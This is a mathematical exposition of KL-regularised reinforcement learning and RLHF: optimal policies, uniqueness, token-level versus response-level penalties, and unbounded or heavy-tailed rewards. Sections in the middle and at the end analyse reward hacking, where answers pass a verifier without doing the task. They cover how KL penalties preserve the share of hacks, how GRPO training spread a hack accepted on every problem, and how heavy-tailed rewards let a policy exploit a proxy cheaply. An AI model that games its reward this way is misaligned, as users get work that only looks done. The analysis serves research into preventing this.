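A developer may want to stay close to several models at once. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, consider the penalty Σ αᵢKL(π‖πᵢ), where π₁, π₂ and so on are the reference policies and the positive weights αᵢ add up to 1. Because logarithms turn weighted sums into products of powers, the penalty is the same as the average under π of

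ln[π(y)/g(y)], where g(y) = π₁(y)^α₁ × π₂(y)^α₂ × ….

The function g is the weighted geometric mean of the references, and its values sum to F ≤ 1. Dividing g by F gives a policy, and the whole penalty equals the KL from that policy minus ln F. The earlier derivation then applies unchanged, so the best policy is proportional to g(y) exp(r(y)/λ), and the best score is λ ln Σ g(y) exp(r(y)/λ).

The constant −ln F is positive whenever the references differ, so every policy has a positive penalty. The constant does not change the maximiser. The optimum's return is guaranteed to be at least that of the normalised geometric mean, but this guarantee does not extend to any of the individual references.

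Zeros have a much larger effect, because a geometric mean excludes any response that has zero probability in one of the references, however small that reference's weight. For example, the ordinary average of the policies (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is the usual reference, for which the optimum gives C a probability of 34%. Their equally weighted geometric mean is (0.66, 0.34, 0) after normalising, for which the optimum is (0.42, 0.58, 0).

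A tiny positive probability does not rule out a response the way a zero does. If one reference gives C a probability of one in a million and has a weight of 0.01, it multiplies g(C) by 0.87, whereas a zero multiplies it by 0. The penalty therefore combines vetoes only if the references contain real zeros, which softmax models do not. If the references do contain zeros, there must be at least one response to which they all give positive probability. Otherwise F is zero, every policy has an infinite penalty and the problem is ill defined. The opposite direction of KL gives the ordinary average of the references, which allows any response that at least one of them allows, as a later section explains.

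### Responses with equal rewards keep their odds

If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential in the formula for their odds equals 1, so the optimum keeps the odds that the reference gave them, for every λ. KL-regularised optimisation therefore cannot shift the odds away from a reward hack, which earns the reward without doing the task, and towards an honest answer with the same reward.

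In the earlier example with rewards 0, 2 and 2, suppose B is an honest answer and C is a hack. B stays three times as likely as C, but both become more common as A becomes rarer. The hack's probability rises from 10% under the reference to 21% at λ = 1, and towards 25% as λ shrinks. If the hack scores slightly higher than the honest answer, a small λ magnifies the difference. With λ = 0.1 and an advantage of 0.2, the odds shift in the hack's favour by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which makes the hack about 2.5 times as likely as the honest answer.

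*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states this as a proposition about automatic verifiers, programs that give a reward of 1 to answers they accept and 0 to the rest. It measures the hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, calculated for each prompt and then averaged. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and the reference has full support, the hack fraction at the KL-regularised optimum equals the reference's for every λ, because optimisation changes how often the policy passes the verifier but not the relative probabilities of the answers that pass.

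When all accepted answers are pooled across prompts, the share of hacks can change even at the exact optimum, because pass rates rise most on prompts where they began low. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this effect alone could raise the pooled share by 0.057.

A test of the proposition used the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The possible responses were the 100 two-digit strings, so every probability could be calculated exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong string. The policy was a small transformer with about 100,000 parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it gave the correct answer with probability 0.441 and had a hack fraction of 0.128. At the KL-regularised optimum, calculated directly for λ from 0.05 to 2, the hack fraction changed by no more than 8.6 billionths.

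Actual training did change the hack fraction. Without a KL penalty, the average over ten runs fell to 0.025 when the verifier accepted a given wrong string on only one problem, and ended at 0.160 when it accepted the same string on all 64. The 0.160 average is uncertain because the runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 and their median was below the starting value. The pattern was clearer with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt. The hack fraction fell by 0.103 when the string was accepted on one problem and rose by 0.663 when it was accepted on all 64.

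Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the parameters that the problems share. When the verifier accepts a wrong string on one problem, training makes that string more likely on other problems too, while training on problems where the verifier rejects it has the opposite effect. A string accepted on every problem has no rejections to offset these increases. When they gave each problem its own copy of the network, the dependence on the number of problems sharing a wrong answer almost disappeared. The odds were still not exactly fixed, because ordinary policy-gradient training favours whichever of two equally rewarded responses is already more likely.

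A KL penalty brings training closer to the invariant optimum, which is a disadvantage if training would otherwise have removed the hacks. When each wrong string passed on only one problem, training reduced the hack fraction by 0.104 at the lower λ but not at all at λ = 0.3. Raising λ also lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. With the hack fraction still at about 0.13, accuracy could not have exceeded roughly 0.87 even if every answer had passed the verifier. The rest of the shortfall comes from answers the verifier rejects, which also keep some probability under the penalty. To favour honest answers under a KL penalty, a developer has to reward them more than the hacks or start from a reference that already gives them more probability.

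## Many states and many steps: how the penalty is added up

KL compares two probability distributions, but a policy contains one distribution for every state, so to define the regulariser ω we need a rule for combining the KLs of different states. We can add them with fixed weights or weight each state by how often the policy visits it. With fixed weights, the regularised problem can have two best policies even though ω is strictly convex in the policy π. Weighting by visits generally makes ω non-convex, but if the reference policy has full support, the best policy is still unique in every state that any policy can reach.

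### Fixed weights and visit weights

With a fixed positive weight w(s) for each state, the penalty is

ω(π) = Σ w(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s)),

where π(·|s) is the policy's distribution over actions in state s. Each term is strictly convex in the probabilities for its own state, so the sum is strictly convex in the whole policy.

The usual penalty in reinforcement learning is instead the expected discounted sum

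ω(π) = E_π Σ γ^t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_ref(·|s_t)),

where s_t is the state at step t. The agent pays a state's KL each time it acts there and pays nothing in states that it never enters. If γ is below 1 and the reference has full support, this penalty is continuous for the same reason that the return is: it has the same formula, with KL in place of the reward.

A two-state example shows the difference. In state 1 the agent can stop for a reward of 3 or continue to state 2 with no immediate reward. In state 2 it can take a hard action with a reward of 6 or an easy one with a reward of 0. Either action ends the episode. A policy is a pair (p, q), where p is the probability of continuing and q is the probability of taking the hard action. The reference policy is (0.5, 1/(1 + e³)), or about (0.5, 0.047). λ is 1, and there is no discounting. The return is 6pq + 3(1 − p).

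Let K₁(p) and K₂(q) be the KLs in the two states. With fixed weights of 1, the penalty is K₁(p) + K₂(q), and the regularised problem has two best policies, (0.93, 0.93) and (0.07, 0.07), which both score 2.37. The return contains the product pq, which is not concave, and this outweighs the convexity of the penalty. The objective also subtracts all of K₂(q), however rarely the agent reaches state 2. Learning the hard action is therefore worthwhile only if the agent usually continues, and vice versa. A tiny increase in the reward for stopping makes the best policy jump to the lower pair.

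With visit weights, the penalty is K₁(p) + pK₂(q), which is not convex. The policies (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.1) have penalties of 0.61 and 0.01, which average 0.31, but the policy halfway between them, (0.3, 0.5), has a penalty of 0.34. Müller and Cayci also point out that the visit-weighted penalty is not generally convex in the policy.

The best policy is nevertheless unique, and we can find it by working backwards. State 2 is a one-step problem, so its best score is λ ln Z = ln(0.047e⁶ + 0.953) = 3.00, with q = 0.953. So continuing is worth 3, the same as stopping. The best policy keeps the reference odds between options of equal value, so p = 0.5 and the total score is 3.00. The choice of q no longer depends on p, because the penalty on q applies only when the agent reaches state 2.

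Some algorithms use fixed weights without having two optima, because they also simplify the return. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) analyse one in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, a version of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which updates the policy in rounds. In each round, it weights the states by how often the previous policy visited them and values each action as if the agent will follow that policy afterwards. The objective then splits into separate one-step problems, each with a unique KL-regularised solution.

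In the example, the first round moves the policy from (0.5, 0.047) to (0.06, 0.95). The probability of continuing falls because the old policy would earn only 0.28 in state 2. The second round accounts for the improvement in state 2 and raises the probability of continuing back to 0.5. Further rounds approach the policy that always continues and always takes the hard action, which has the highest return. Neu and colleagues prove that the exact version of TRPO converges to a policy that maximises the unregularised return.

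### Regularised Bellman operators

Working backwards requires a last step. For tasks that never end, Geist and colleagues replace it with a fixed-point argument. Start with any guess v(s) of the best regularised score from each state, and let

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now if the guess is right about what follows. Let Ω be the penalty in a single state, with λ included. The regularised Bellman evaluation operator for a policy π turns the guess v into a new one,

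(T_π v)(s) = Σ π(a|s)Q(s, a) − Ω(π(·|s)),

and the optimality operator T chooses the best probabilities in each state:

(Tv)(s) = max over π(·|s) of [Σ π(a|s)Q(s, a) − Ω(π(·|s))].

As a function of the numbers Q(s, a), this maximum is the convex conjugate of Ω, written Ω*. If Ω is strongly convex, as λKL is, only one distribution attains the maximum, and the gradient of Ω* gives its probabilities. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, write out the KL case, which in the notation used here is

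Ω*(Q(s, ·)) = λ ln Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

This is the one-step best score, λ ln Z, with Q in place of the reward.

The operator T brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose that Tv₁ exceeds Tv₂ in some state, and let π₁ be the policy that attains the maximum for v₁. Using π₁ with v₂ cannot give more than Tv₂, so

Tv₁ − Tv₂ ≤ T_π₁v₁ − T_π₁v₂.

The rewards and penalties on the right are the same for both guesses, so they cancel and leave γ times an average of v₁ − v₂ over next states. Each application of the operator therefore multiplies the largest difference between the guesses by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 falls below 0.1 after 44 applications. An operator with this property is called a contraction and has exactly one fixed point, here v*.

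Geist and colleagues then prove that exactly one policy is optimal from every state. Let π* choose the maximising distribution in each state when the guess is v*. Its value is v*, because v* is a fixed point of T. No other policy does better from any state, since T gives at least as much as T_π for every policy π, and applying both operators repeatedly preserves this order. Only π* has value v* in every state, because any such policy must attain the maximum in each state, and only one distribution does so. The proof does not use convexity of the total penalty in π.

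The best policy therefore does not depend on where the agent starts. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in state 2 should still take the hard action with probability 0.953. Under the fixed-weight penalty, that probability is also best for an agent that starts in state 2, but for an agent that starts in state 1, the best q is 0.93 or 0.07.

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the state. Sinha and colleagues study regularised learning when the agent has only a memory of past observations. They prove that the learned values converge to a unique fixed point, but of an artificial problem whose rewards and transitions are averages over the hidden states. These averages depend on the policy that collected the data, so changing that policy can change the limit. Regularisation makes the limit unique for a given data-collecting policy, but it does not make the resulting policy optimal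 for the original problem.

### States the agent never reaches

The theorem guarantees uniqueness for a policy that is optimal from every state. If the objective instead fixes the starting state, the optimal policy may not be unique, because behaviour in a state that the agent never reaches affects neither the return nor the visit-weighted penalty. In the two-state example, q has no effect on the score when p = 0. If the reference policy never continued, only policies with p = 0 could have a finite score, so the objective would not determine q.

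Under full support, the KL-regularised optimum gives every action some probability, so it reaches every state that any policy can reach. The optimal policy is therefore undetermined only at states that no policy can reach from the start. Müller and Cayci rule out such states by assuming that every policy with full support visits every state. With a penalty such as the squared distance, the best policy can give an action zero probability, and may then never reach the states that action leads to.

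A fixed-weight penalty determines behaviour even in states the policy never reaches. Departing from the reference in those states increases the penalty without increasing the return, so the best policy copies the reference there.

### A convex problem in visit frequencies

Uniqueness also follows from a change of variables. Let ν(s, a) be the discounted frequency with which a policy visits state s and takes action a:

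ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Let d(s) be the sum of ν(s, a) over actions, which is the total frequency of state s. A set of nonnegative numbers ν is possible exactly when

d(s) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′)ν(s′, a′)

in every state, where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum runs over previous states and actions. These conditions are linear, so mixtures of possible frequencies are also possible. The return is linear too: it equals Σ ν(s, a)r(s, a)/(1 − γ). The policy is recoverable as π(a|s) = ν(s, a)/d(s) wherever d(s) is positive.

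In these variables, the visit-weighted penalty is

[1/(1 − γ)] Σ ν(s, a) ln[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)],

with π computed from ν. Neu and colleagues prove that this function is convex in ν. They work with the average reward per step, and note that their theory extends to discounted problems.

To see why the maximiser is unique, take two sets of frequencies ν₁ and ν₂ that come from policies π₁ and π₂. Let m be the average of the two sets, and π_m the policy recovered from m. The average penalty of ν₁ and ν₂ exceeds the penalty of m by

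[1/(2(1 − γ))] × [Σ d₁(s) KL(π₁(·|s)‖π_m(·|s)) + Σ d₂(s) KL(π₂(·|s)‖π_m(·|s))].

This gap is never negative. If ν₁ and ν₂ are both optimal, it must be zero, since otherwise m would score higher than either. Then π₁ agrees with π_m in every state that π₁ visits, and the same holds for π₂. Both policies therefore produce the same frequencies as π_m, so ν₁ = ν₂.

The two-state example shows what the change of variables does. The policies (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.1) reach state 2 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, and take the hard action with total probabilities 0.09 and 0.05. Averaging these probabilities gives 0.3 and 0.07, which corresponds to the policy (0.3, 0.23). Its penalty is 0.14, below the two original policies' average of 0.31. Averaging the policies directly gives (0.3, 0.5), which takes the hard action with total probability 0.15, more than either original.

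Neu and colleagues show that the dual of this convex problem leads to a regularised Bellman equation. The dual has one variable per state, and these variables serve as the state values v(s).

### How fast the optimum changes as λ shrinks

The convex form also lets Müller and Cayci describe the whole path of optimal policies as λ falls. Let t = 1/λ, so that t = 0 corresponds to the reference policy. The optimal probabilities then satisfy

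dπ_t(a|s)/dt = π_t(a|s)A_t(s, a),

where A_t(s, a), the advantage, is the return gained by taking action a once in state s and then following π_t, compared with following π_t throughout. An action's probability grows while its advantage is positive and shrinks while it is negative.

Once the policy is nearly optimal for J, the advantage of each suboptimal action is close to minus its true long-run shortfall, so the lost return falls roughly like e^(−Δ/λ), where Δ is the smallest shortfall. Müller and Cayci also prove a lower bound with the same exponential factor, so no faster exponential rate is possible in general.

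| λ | Probability of continuing | Probability of the hard action | Return | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 4.36 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9999 | 5.85 | 4.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 5.9996 | 5.06 |

In the two-state example, stopping gives a return 3 below the best and the easy action gives one 6 below, so Δ = 3. For small λ, the lost return is close to 63e^(−3/λ). At λ = 0.25 this is 0.0004, while the general bound, λω for the best unregularised policy, is 0.94.

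### The KL between whole trajectories

The visit-weighted sum is also the KL divergence between complete histories. Let a trajectory τ be the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Its probability under π is

P_π(τ) = μ(s₀) π(a₀|s₀) P(s₁|s₀, a₀) π(a₁|s₁) P(s₂|s₁, a₁) ….

The probability under the reference policy has the same factors μ and P, because changing the policy does not change the environment. They cancel from the ratio, so

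ln[P_π(τ)/P_ref(τ)] = Σ ln[π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)].

Averaging over trajectories drawn from π makes the left side the KL between trajectory distributions. On the right, averaging each term over the action chosen in s_t gives the KL in that state. This yields the chain rule:

KL(P_π‖P_ref) = E_π Σ KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_ref(·|s_t)).

The best policy in the two-state example stops with probability 0.5, continues and takes the hard action with probability 0.476, and continues and takes the easy action with probability 0.024. Under the reference policy, the last two probabilities are swapped. The KL between the two trajectory distributions is 1.36. The per-step calculation gives the same result, because the KL is zero in state 1 and 2.72 in state 2, which the policy reaches half the time.

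Observing less of a trajectory never increases the KL, as *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives from the general chain rule. For example, if we recorded only whether the agent stopped in state 1, the KL would be zero, since both policies stop there half the time.

The direction of the KL divergence determines how much each state counts in the total penalty. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that, in the chain rule, histories are drawn from the distribution in the first position. Reverse KL puts the policy first, so it weights each state by how often the policy visits it. If the reference came first, the weights would depend on the reference's visits, which do not change as the policy learns.

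### Tokens and whole responses

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The chosen token determines the next state, so the KL between two distributions over whole responses is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. RLHF therefore has the same objective whether we treat the whole response as one action, as in the bandit description, or each token as a separate action.

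*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) notes that the equality holds only if the sum includes the decision to end the response. If the policy and the reference write identical text, but at some point the policy ends the response with probability 0.5 and the reference with probability 0.1, that decision adds 0.51 nats to the penalty each time the policy reaches it. A calculation that leaves out the end marker gives a penalty of zero.

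*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* also applies the chain rule to agents that can express the same action in many strings. The KL over strings equals the KL over actions plus the expected KL over wordings given the action. If wording affects neither the reward nor what happens next, the best policy keeps the reference's distribution over wordings, which makes the wording term zero. Optimising over text then gives the same result as optimising over actions.

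With deterministic transitions, as in text generation, the one-step formula still gives the best policy over whole responses. It fails when transitions are random, because the policy cannot change the transition probabilities. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. At λ = 1, the formula applied to whole trajectories would give the second action a value of ln(½ + ½e²) = 1.43, but its expected reward is 1. Answers from external tools can also be random. Zhang includes only the tokens that the policy generates in the policy's likelihood, not tool outputs.

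Zhang also shows that improving each token separately can have a different target from improving whole responses. The token-level target uses the advantages of the policy that generated the data, as TRPO does. In the two-state example, it leads to (0.06, 0.95) instead of (0.5, 0.95). Replacing those advantages with the optimal regularised values recovers the response-level target.

A related mistake can arise when a program computes gradients. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain that differentiating the KL at each token separately ignores how that token affects later ones, and so gives only part of the gradient of the response-level KL. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the response-level gradient weights each token by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones, while the token-level gradient uses only its own.

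In the two-state example, the partial gradient leaves out the penalty in state 2 that results from continuing. When it is combined with the correct gradient of the return, the combined gradient is zero at (0.94, 0.95), which scores 2.54, compared with 3.00 at the true optimum. Subtracting the penalty from the reward at each token avoids this error if each token also receives credit for all later rewards, because those rewards include the later penalties.

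### When the sum is finite

If the reference gives every action in every state a probability of at least p_min, the KL in each state is at most ln(1/p_min). The discounted penalty is therefore at most

ln(1/p_min)/(1 − γ).

With p_min = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 460 nats. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that discounting is equivalent to a process that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, and *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) states that the expected length of this process is on the order of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The stopping probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel along with the rest of the environment's terms. The discounted penalty is therefore the KL between the two policies' distributions over trajectories of random length.

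If the process never ends and there is no discounting, the total penalty can be infinite even when the reference has full support. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever and chooses between two actions, and the reference chooses each with probability 1/2. A policy that always chooses the first action has a KL of ln 2 at each step. Its total penalty is 6.9 for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99, but infinite for γ = 1. The undiscounted total is infinite even for a policy that chooses the first action 51% of the time, which has a KL of only 0.0002 nats per step. Among policies that use the same probabilities at every step, only the reference itself has a finite undiscounted penalty, so the penalty acts as a hard constraint whatever λ is.

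A best policy still exists if the return is finite and upper semicontinuous. The total penalty is the limit of sums over the first n steps. These sums are continuous in π and never fall as n grows, so their limit is lower semicontinuous. The penalty is also zero at the reference, so the existence argument works under those conditions on the return. Undiscounted returns may not meet them. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) needs a separate assumption to make these returns finite, and gives an example in which the return is discontinuous at the optimal policy.

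Tasks that end need no discounting if no policy can postpone the end indefinitely. If each step ends the episode with probability at least δ, whatever the agent does, the expected number of steps is at most 1/δ and the penalty is at most ln(1/p_min)/δ. *Parameterized MDPs and Reinforcement Learning Problems* (2020) uses a similar condition, a final state reachable from every other state, to keep the entropy of whole paths finite. For language models, a maximum response length is enough. With at most 1,000 tokens and a smallest token probability of one in a billion, the penalty is at most about 20,700 nats.

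Neu and colleagues instead use the long-run average penalty per step, which stays below ln(1/p_min) even if the task never ends. Like Müller and Montúfar, they assume that each policy has a single long-run distribution. All these bounds also need a positive p_min, which full support guarantees only when there are finitely many states and actions. In more general spaces, even the discounted sum of KLs can diverge (*A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces*, 2023).

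## Infinitely many responses and unbounded rewards

With infinitely many responses, the KL-regularised problem can be ill defined even if the reference policy π_ref has full support. The least upper bound of the scores is still λ ln Z, but the partition function Z is now an infinite sum or an integral, which may diverge. Even if Z is finite, a best policy exists only if the policy given by the usual formula has finite expected reward and finite KL. Both are finite if the reward is bounded above.

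### Why the finite proof fails

If texts can be any length, they form an infinite list that can be ordered by length. A robot's actions, such as the torque on a joint, usually vary continuously, so densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums.

The existence proof for finitely many responses takes a sequence of policies whose scores approach the least upper bound and finds a subsequence that converges to a policy. With infinitely many responses, there may be no such subsequence. For example, suppose the nth policy always gives response n. Response k then has probability zero under every policy after the kth, so the only possible limit gives every response probability zero, which is not a policy. The set of policies is therefore not compact, although it is still closed and bounded.

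The KL penalty also stops being continuous. Infinitely many positive probabilities can add up to 1 only if they approach zero, so the reference has no smallest probability and the KL has no upper limit. If π_ref(n) = 2^(−n), moving 1% of the probability to response 10,000 raises the KL from 0 to about 69, and moving the same 1% to response 1,000,000 raises it to about 6,900.

### The least upper bound is λ ln Z

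Let Z_N be the part of the sum for Z that covers the first N responses. If policies can use only these responses, the problem is finite and the best score is λ ln Z_N. As N grows, Z_N rises towards Z, so these best scores come arbitrarily close to λ ln Z, or grow without limit if Z is infinite.

Suppose Z is finite, and let π* be the policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ). As with finitely many responses, any policy π with finite expected reward and finite KL from the reference scores λ ln Z − λKL(π‖π*). Its score therefore can't exceed λ ln Z, and only π* could reach that bound. The KL of π* from the reference is its expected reward divided by λ, minus ln Z, so if its expected reward is infinite, its KL is too. The score of π* is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and the problem has no maximiser.

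*The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) gives both parts of this result for general probability spaces. The formula for the least upper bound holds whenever Z is finite. For π* to attain that bound, the theorem also assumes that the average of |r| exp(r/λ) under the reference is finite.

### A reward that grows with length

Suppose π_ref(n) = 2^(−n) and r(n) = n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, n could be the number of tokens in a response, if the reference stops after each token with probability 1/2 and the reward is one point per token. Then

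Z = Σ 2^(−n) e^(n/λ) = Σ (e^(1/λ)/2)^n.

This geometric series converges only if e^(1/λ) is below 2, which means that λ must be above 1/ln 2, or about 1.44.

| λ | Expected reward of the best policy | KL from the reference | Best score, λ ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.57 | 0.06 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 5.69 | 1.30 | 3.09 |
| 1.5 | 38.3 | 21.9 | 5.43 |
| 1.45 | 287 | 192 | 8.20 |
| 1.44 or less | no best policy | | no upper limit |

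Always giving response n has a return of n and a KL of n ln 2. At λ = 1 its score is about 0.307n, which grows without limit as n increases. At λ = 1/ln 2, every such policy scores zero, but choosing uniformly among the first N responses scores about 1.44 ln N, which also has no upper limit.

Language models have much longer responses, so a much smaller reward per token has the same effect. If the reference model stops after each token with probability 1/500 and λ = 0.05, Z is infinite when the reward rises by more than about 0.0001 per token. A length limit makes Z finite and the problem well defined, but it also largely determines the optimum. With a reward of 0.001 per token and a limit of 4,096 tokens, about 0.03% of the reference model's responses reach the limit, compared with about 90% of the optimal policy's.

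### A quadratic reward

Suppose the action x can be any real number, the reference policy is standard normal, with a density that is positive everywhere, and the reward is x². Z is the average of exp(x²/λ) under the reference, which is finite only for λ above 2, where it equals √(λ/(λ − 2)). The best policy is then normal with variance λ/(λ − 2). At λ = 4, the variance and the expected reward are both 2, and the best score is 1.39.

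For λ at or below 2, normal policies with large enough variance reach arbitrarily high scores. A normal policy with mean zero and variance v has return v and KL (v − 1 − ln v)/2. At λ = 2, its score is 1 + ln v, which grows without limit as v increases.

### A finite Z without a maximiser

Now let π_ref(n) be proportional to 2^(−n)/n², with r(n) = n and λ = 1/ln 2. The factor exp(n/λ) is 2^n, which cancels the 2^(−n) in the reference policy and leaves a constant multiple of the sum of 1/n². This sum converges, so Z is finite. Z is about 2.83, and the least upper bound of the scores is about 1.498.

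The formula gives a policy π* proportional to 1/n². Its expected reward is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which diverges. Every policy with a finite score therefore scores below the bound. If we cut π* off after 10 responses and rescale it, it scores 1.412 with an expected reward of 1.9. Cutting it off after 1,000 responses raises the score to 1.4975 and the expected reward to 4.6. A later cut-off always scores higher.

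This example contradicts a corollary in a recent note. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, states that the maximum is attained at π* whenever Z is finite. The note's own discussion of general spaces supplies what the corollary needs. For any t > 0, r is at most e^(tr)/t, so

r e^(r/λ) ≤ e^((1/λ + t)r)/t.

If Z is finite for a slightly smaller λ, the right-hand side has a finite average under the reference for some small t, so π* has a finite expected reward. The failure can therefore occur only at the smallest λ for which Z is finite. In the example, a best policy exists for every larger λ, and Z is infinite for every smaller one.

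### Rewards that are bounded above

Perlaza and colleagues minimise an expected loss plus λ times the relative entropy, where the loss is never negative but can be arbitrarily large. They prove that if the reference is a probability distribution, this problem has exactly one solution for every λ > 0. A reward that never exceeds some constant c can be written as c minus such a loss, so the theorem covers all rewards that are bounded above, including those with no lower bound.

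If L is the loss, exp(−L/λ) lies between 0 and 1, so its average under the reference is at most 1. The average is positive if the loss is finite on some set to which the reference gives positive probability. The second condition holds because L exp(−L/λ) is never more than λ/e, so the expected loss of π* is finite. If we change the reward in the normal example from x² to −x², the best policy exists for every λ and has variance λ/(λ + 2).

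The best single action in that example is x = 0, but always taking it has infinite KL because the reference gives every single point probability zero. The optimal policy also takes x = 0 with probability zero, however small λ is, although it concentrates around 0 as λ shrinks. Perlaza and colleagues call a reference "consistent" if it gives positive probability to the set of models with the lowest loss that the reference can reach. They prove that the optimum gives this set positive probability only if the reference is consistent.

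The theorem can fail if the reference weights do not add up to 1. With an entropy bonus over an infinite list, every response has weight 1, so if all losses are equal, Z is a sum of infinitely many equal terms and diverges. If response n instead has a loss of 2 ln n, Z is the sum of n^(−2/λ), which converges only for λ below 2. Stronger regularisation (λ ≥ 2) makes the problem ill defined because the bonus for spreading probability over more responses outweighs the loss. The same difficulty arises when the reference is length on the real line, where relative entropy falls without limit.

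For problems with many steps, *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* gives a similar guarantee. The states and actions can come from any complete separable metric space, such as a countably infinite set or Euclidean space. If costs are bounded, future costs are discounted and the reference is a probability distribution, there is a unique optimal policy. Its formula is the same as for finitely many actions, except that an integral replaces the sum in each state's partition function. This integral is finite because the action values Q(s, a) are bounded when costs are bounded and discounted.

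The rewards and transition probabilities need not be continuous, whereas the usual existence theorems without a regulariser require some continuity. Suppose an action is a number a from 0 to 1 and its reward is a, except at a = 1, where the reward is 0. Without a penalty there is no best action, since every action below 1 is worse than a slightly larger one. With a KL penalty, a uniform reference and λ = 1, the unique optimum is the policy with density proportional to e^a, which has an expected reward of 0.58. The drop at a = 1 has no effect because the reference gives that point probability zero. The KL penalty therefore produces a best policy where none existed, which cannot happen with finitely many actions because a best policy already exists without a regulariser.

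*A Note on Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Optimization* (Šiška and Zhang, 2026) uses the same existence result and extends the one-step identity. A policy π whose log-density relative to the reference is bounded falls short of the best score by λ times the expected discounted sum of KL(π‖π*) over the states that π visits. The paper's convergence proof for an algorithm with continuous actions also assumes bounded costs.

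Work on algorithms often assumes these conditions instead of proving them. *FLAG* (2026), a method for continuous control, assumes a finite partition function at every state and iteration. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) requires a bounded action space and a bounded KL to keep the penalised reward bounded, and its convergence theorem assumes finitely many actions. A bounded action space alone would not bound the KL, since a policy can concentrate on an arbitrarily small interval.

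In language-model alignment, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) transforms rewards that lie between 0 and 1 and proves that Z is finite if the transformation is bounded above. It adds that this condition is not necessary. For instance, if the original reward q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, the transformation −ln(1 − q) has no upper bound, but Z is finite for every λ above 1.

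### Heavy-tailed rewards

In the first two examples, a large enough λ makes the problem well defined because very high rewards are exponentially rare under the reference. The probability of a reward above x falls like 2^(−x) in one and roughly like e^(−x/2) in the other. A reward is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential. The factor exp(x/λ) then grows faster than the probability falls, whatever the value of λ, so Z is infinite and the KL-regularised problem has no finite value.

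Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what this means for RLHF. They prove (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, any reward level and any positive ε, there is another distribution whose expected reward is above that level and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε.

The proof takes a high reward threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, where c is a constant, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. Rewards above t then contribute at least c to the mean. The KL is at most about (c/t) ln(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t grows.

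Suppose the reference gives a reward above x with probability x^(−3), for x ≥ 1, so that its expected reward is 1.5. With c = 100:

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Expected reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 151 | 0.22 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 151 | 0.003 |
| 1 billion | 0.00001% | 151 | 0.000005 |

If rewards under the reference policy have a tail heavier than exponential, moving probability c/t to responses with reward about t raises the expected reward by about c. A larger c raises the expected reward to any level, and a large enough t keeps the KL negligible. With an exponential tail such as 2^(−x), the same change has a KL of about (c/t) × t ln 2 = c ln 2, which does not shrink as t grows.

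Theorem 2 covers light tails, where a bounded KL implies a bounded expected reward and the gain in reward approaches zero with the KL. The formula for the least upper bound gives a direct version of this. For every λ at which Z is finite,

J(π) ≤ λKL(π‖π_ref) + λ ln Z.

In the example with reference 2^(−n) and reward n, the reference has an expected reward of 2. Taking λ = 11 shows that no policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 from the reference can have an expected reward above 2.21.

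Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. Kwa and colleagues reweight whole responses according to their reward, then choose token probabilities that reproduce the new distribution. By the chain rule, the KL summed over tokens is as small as the KL over whole responses.

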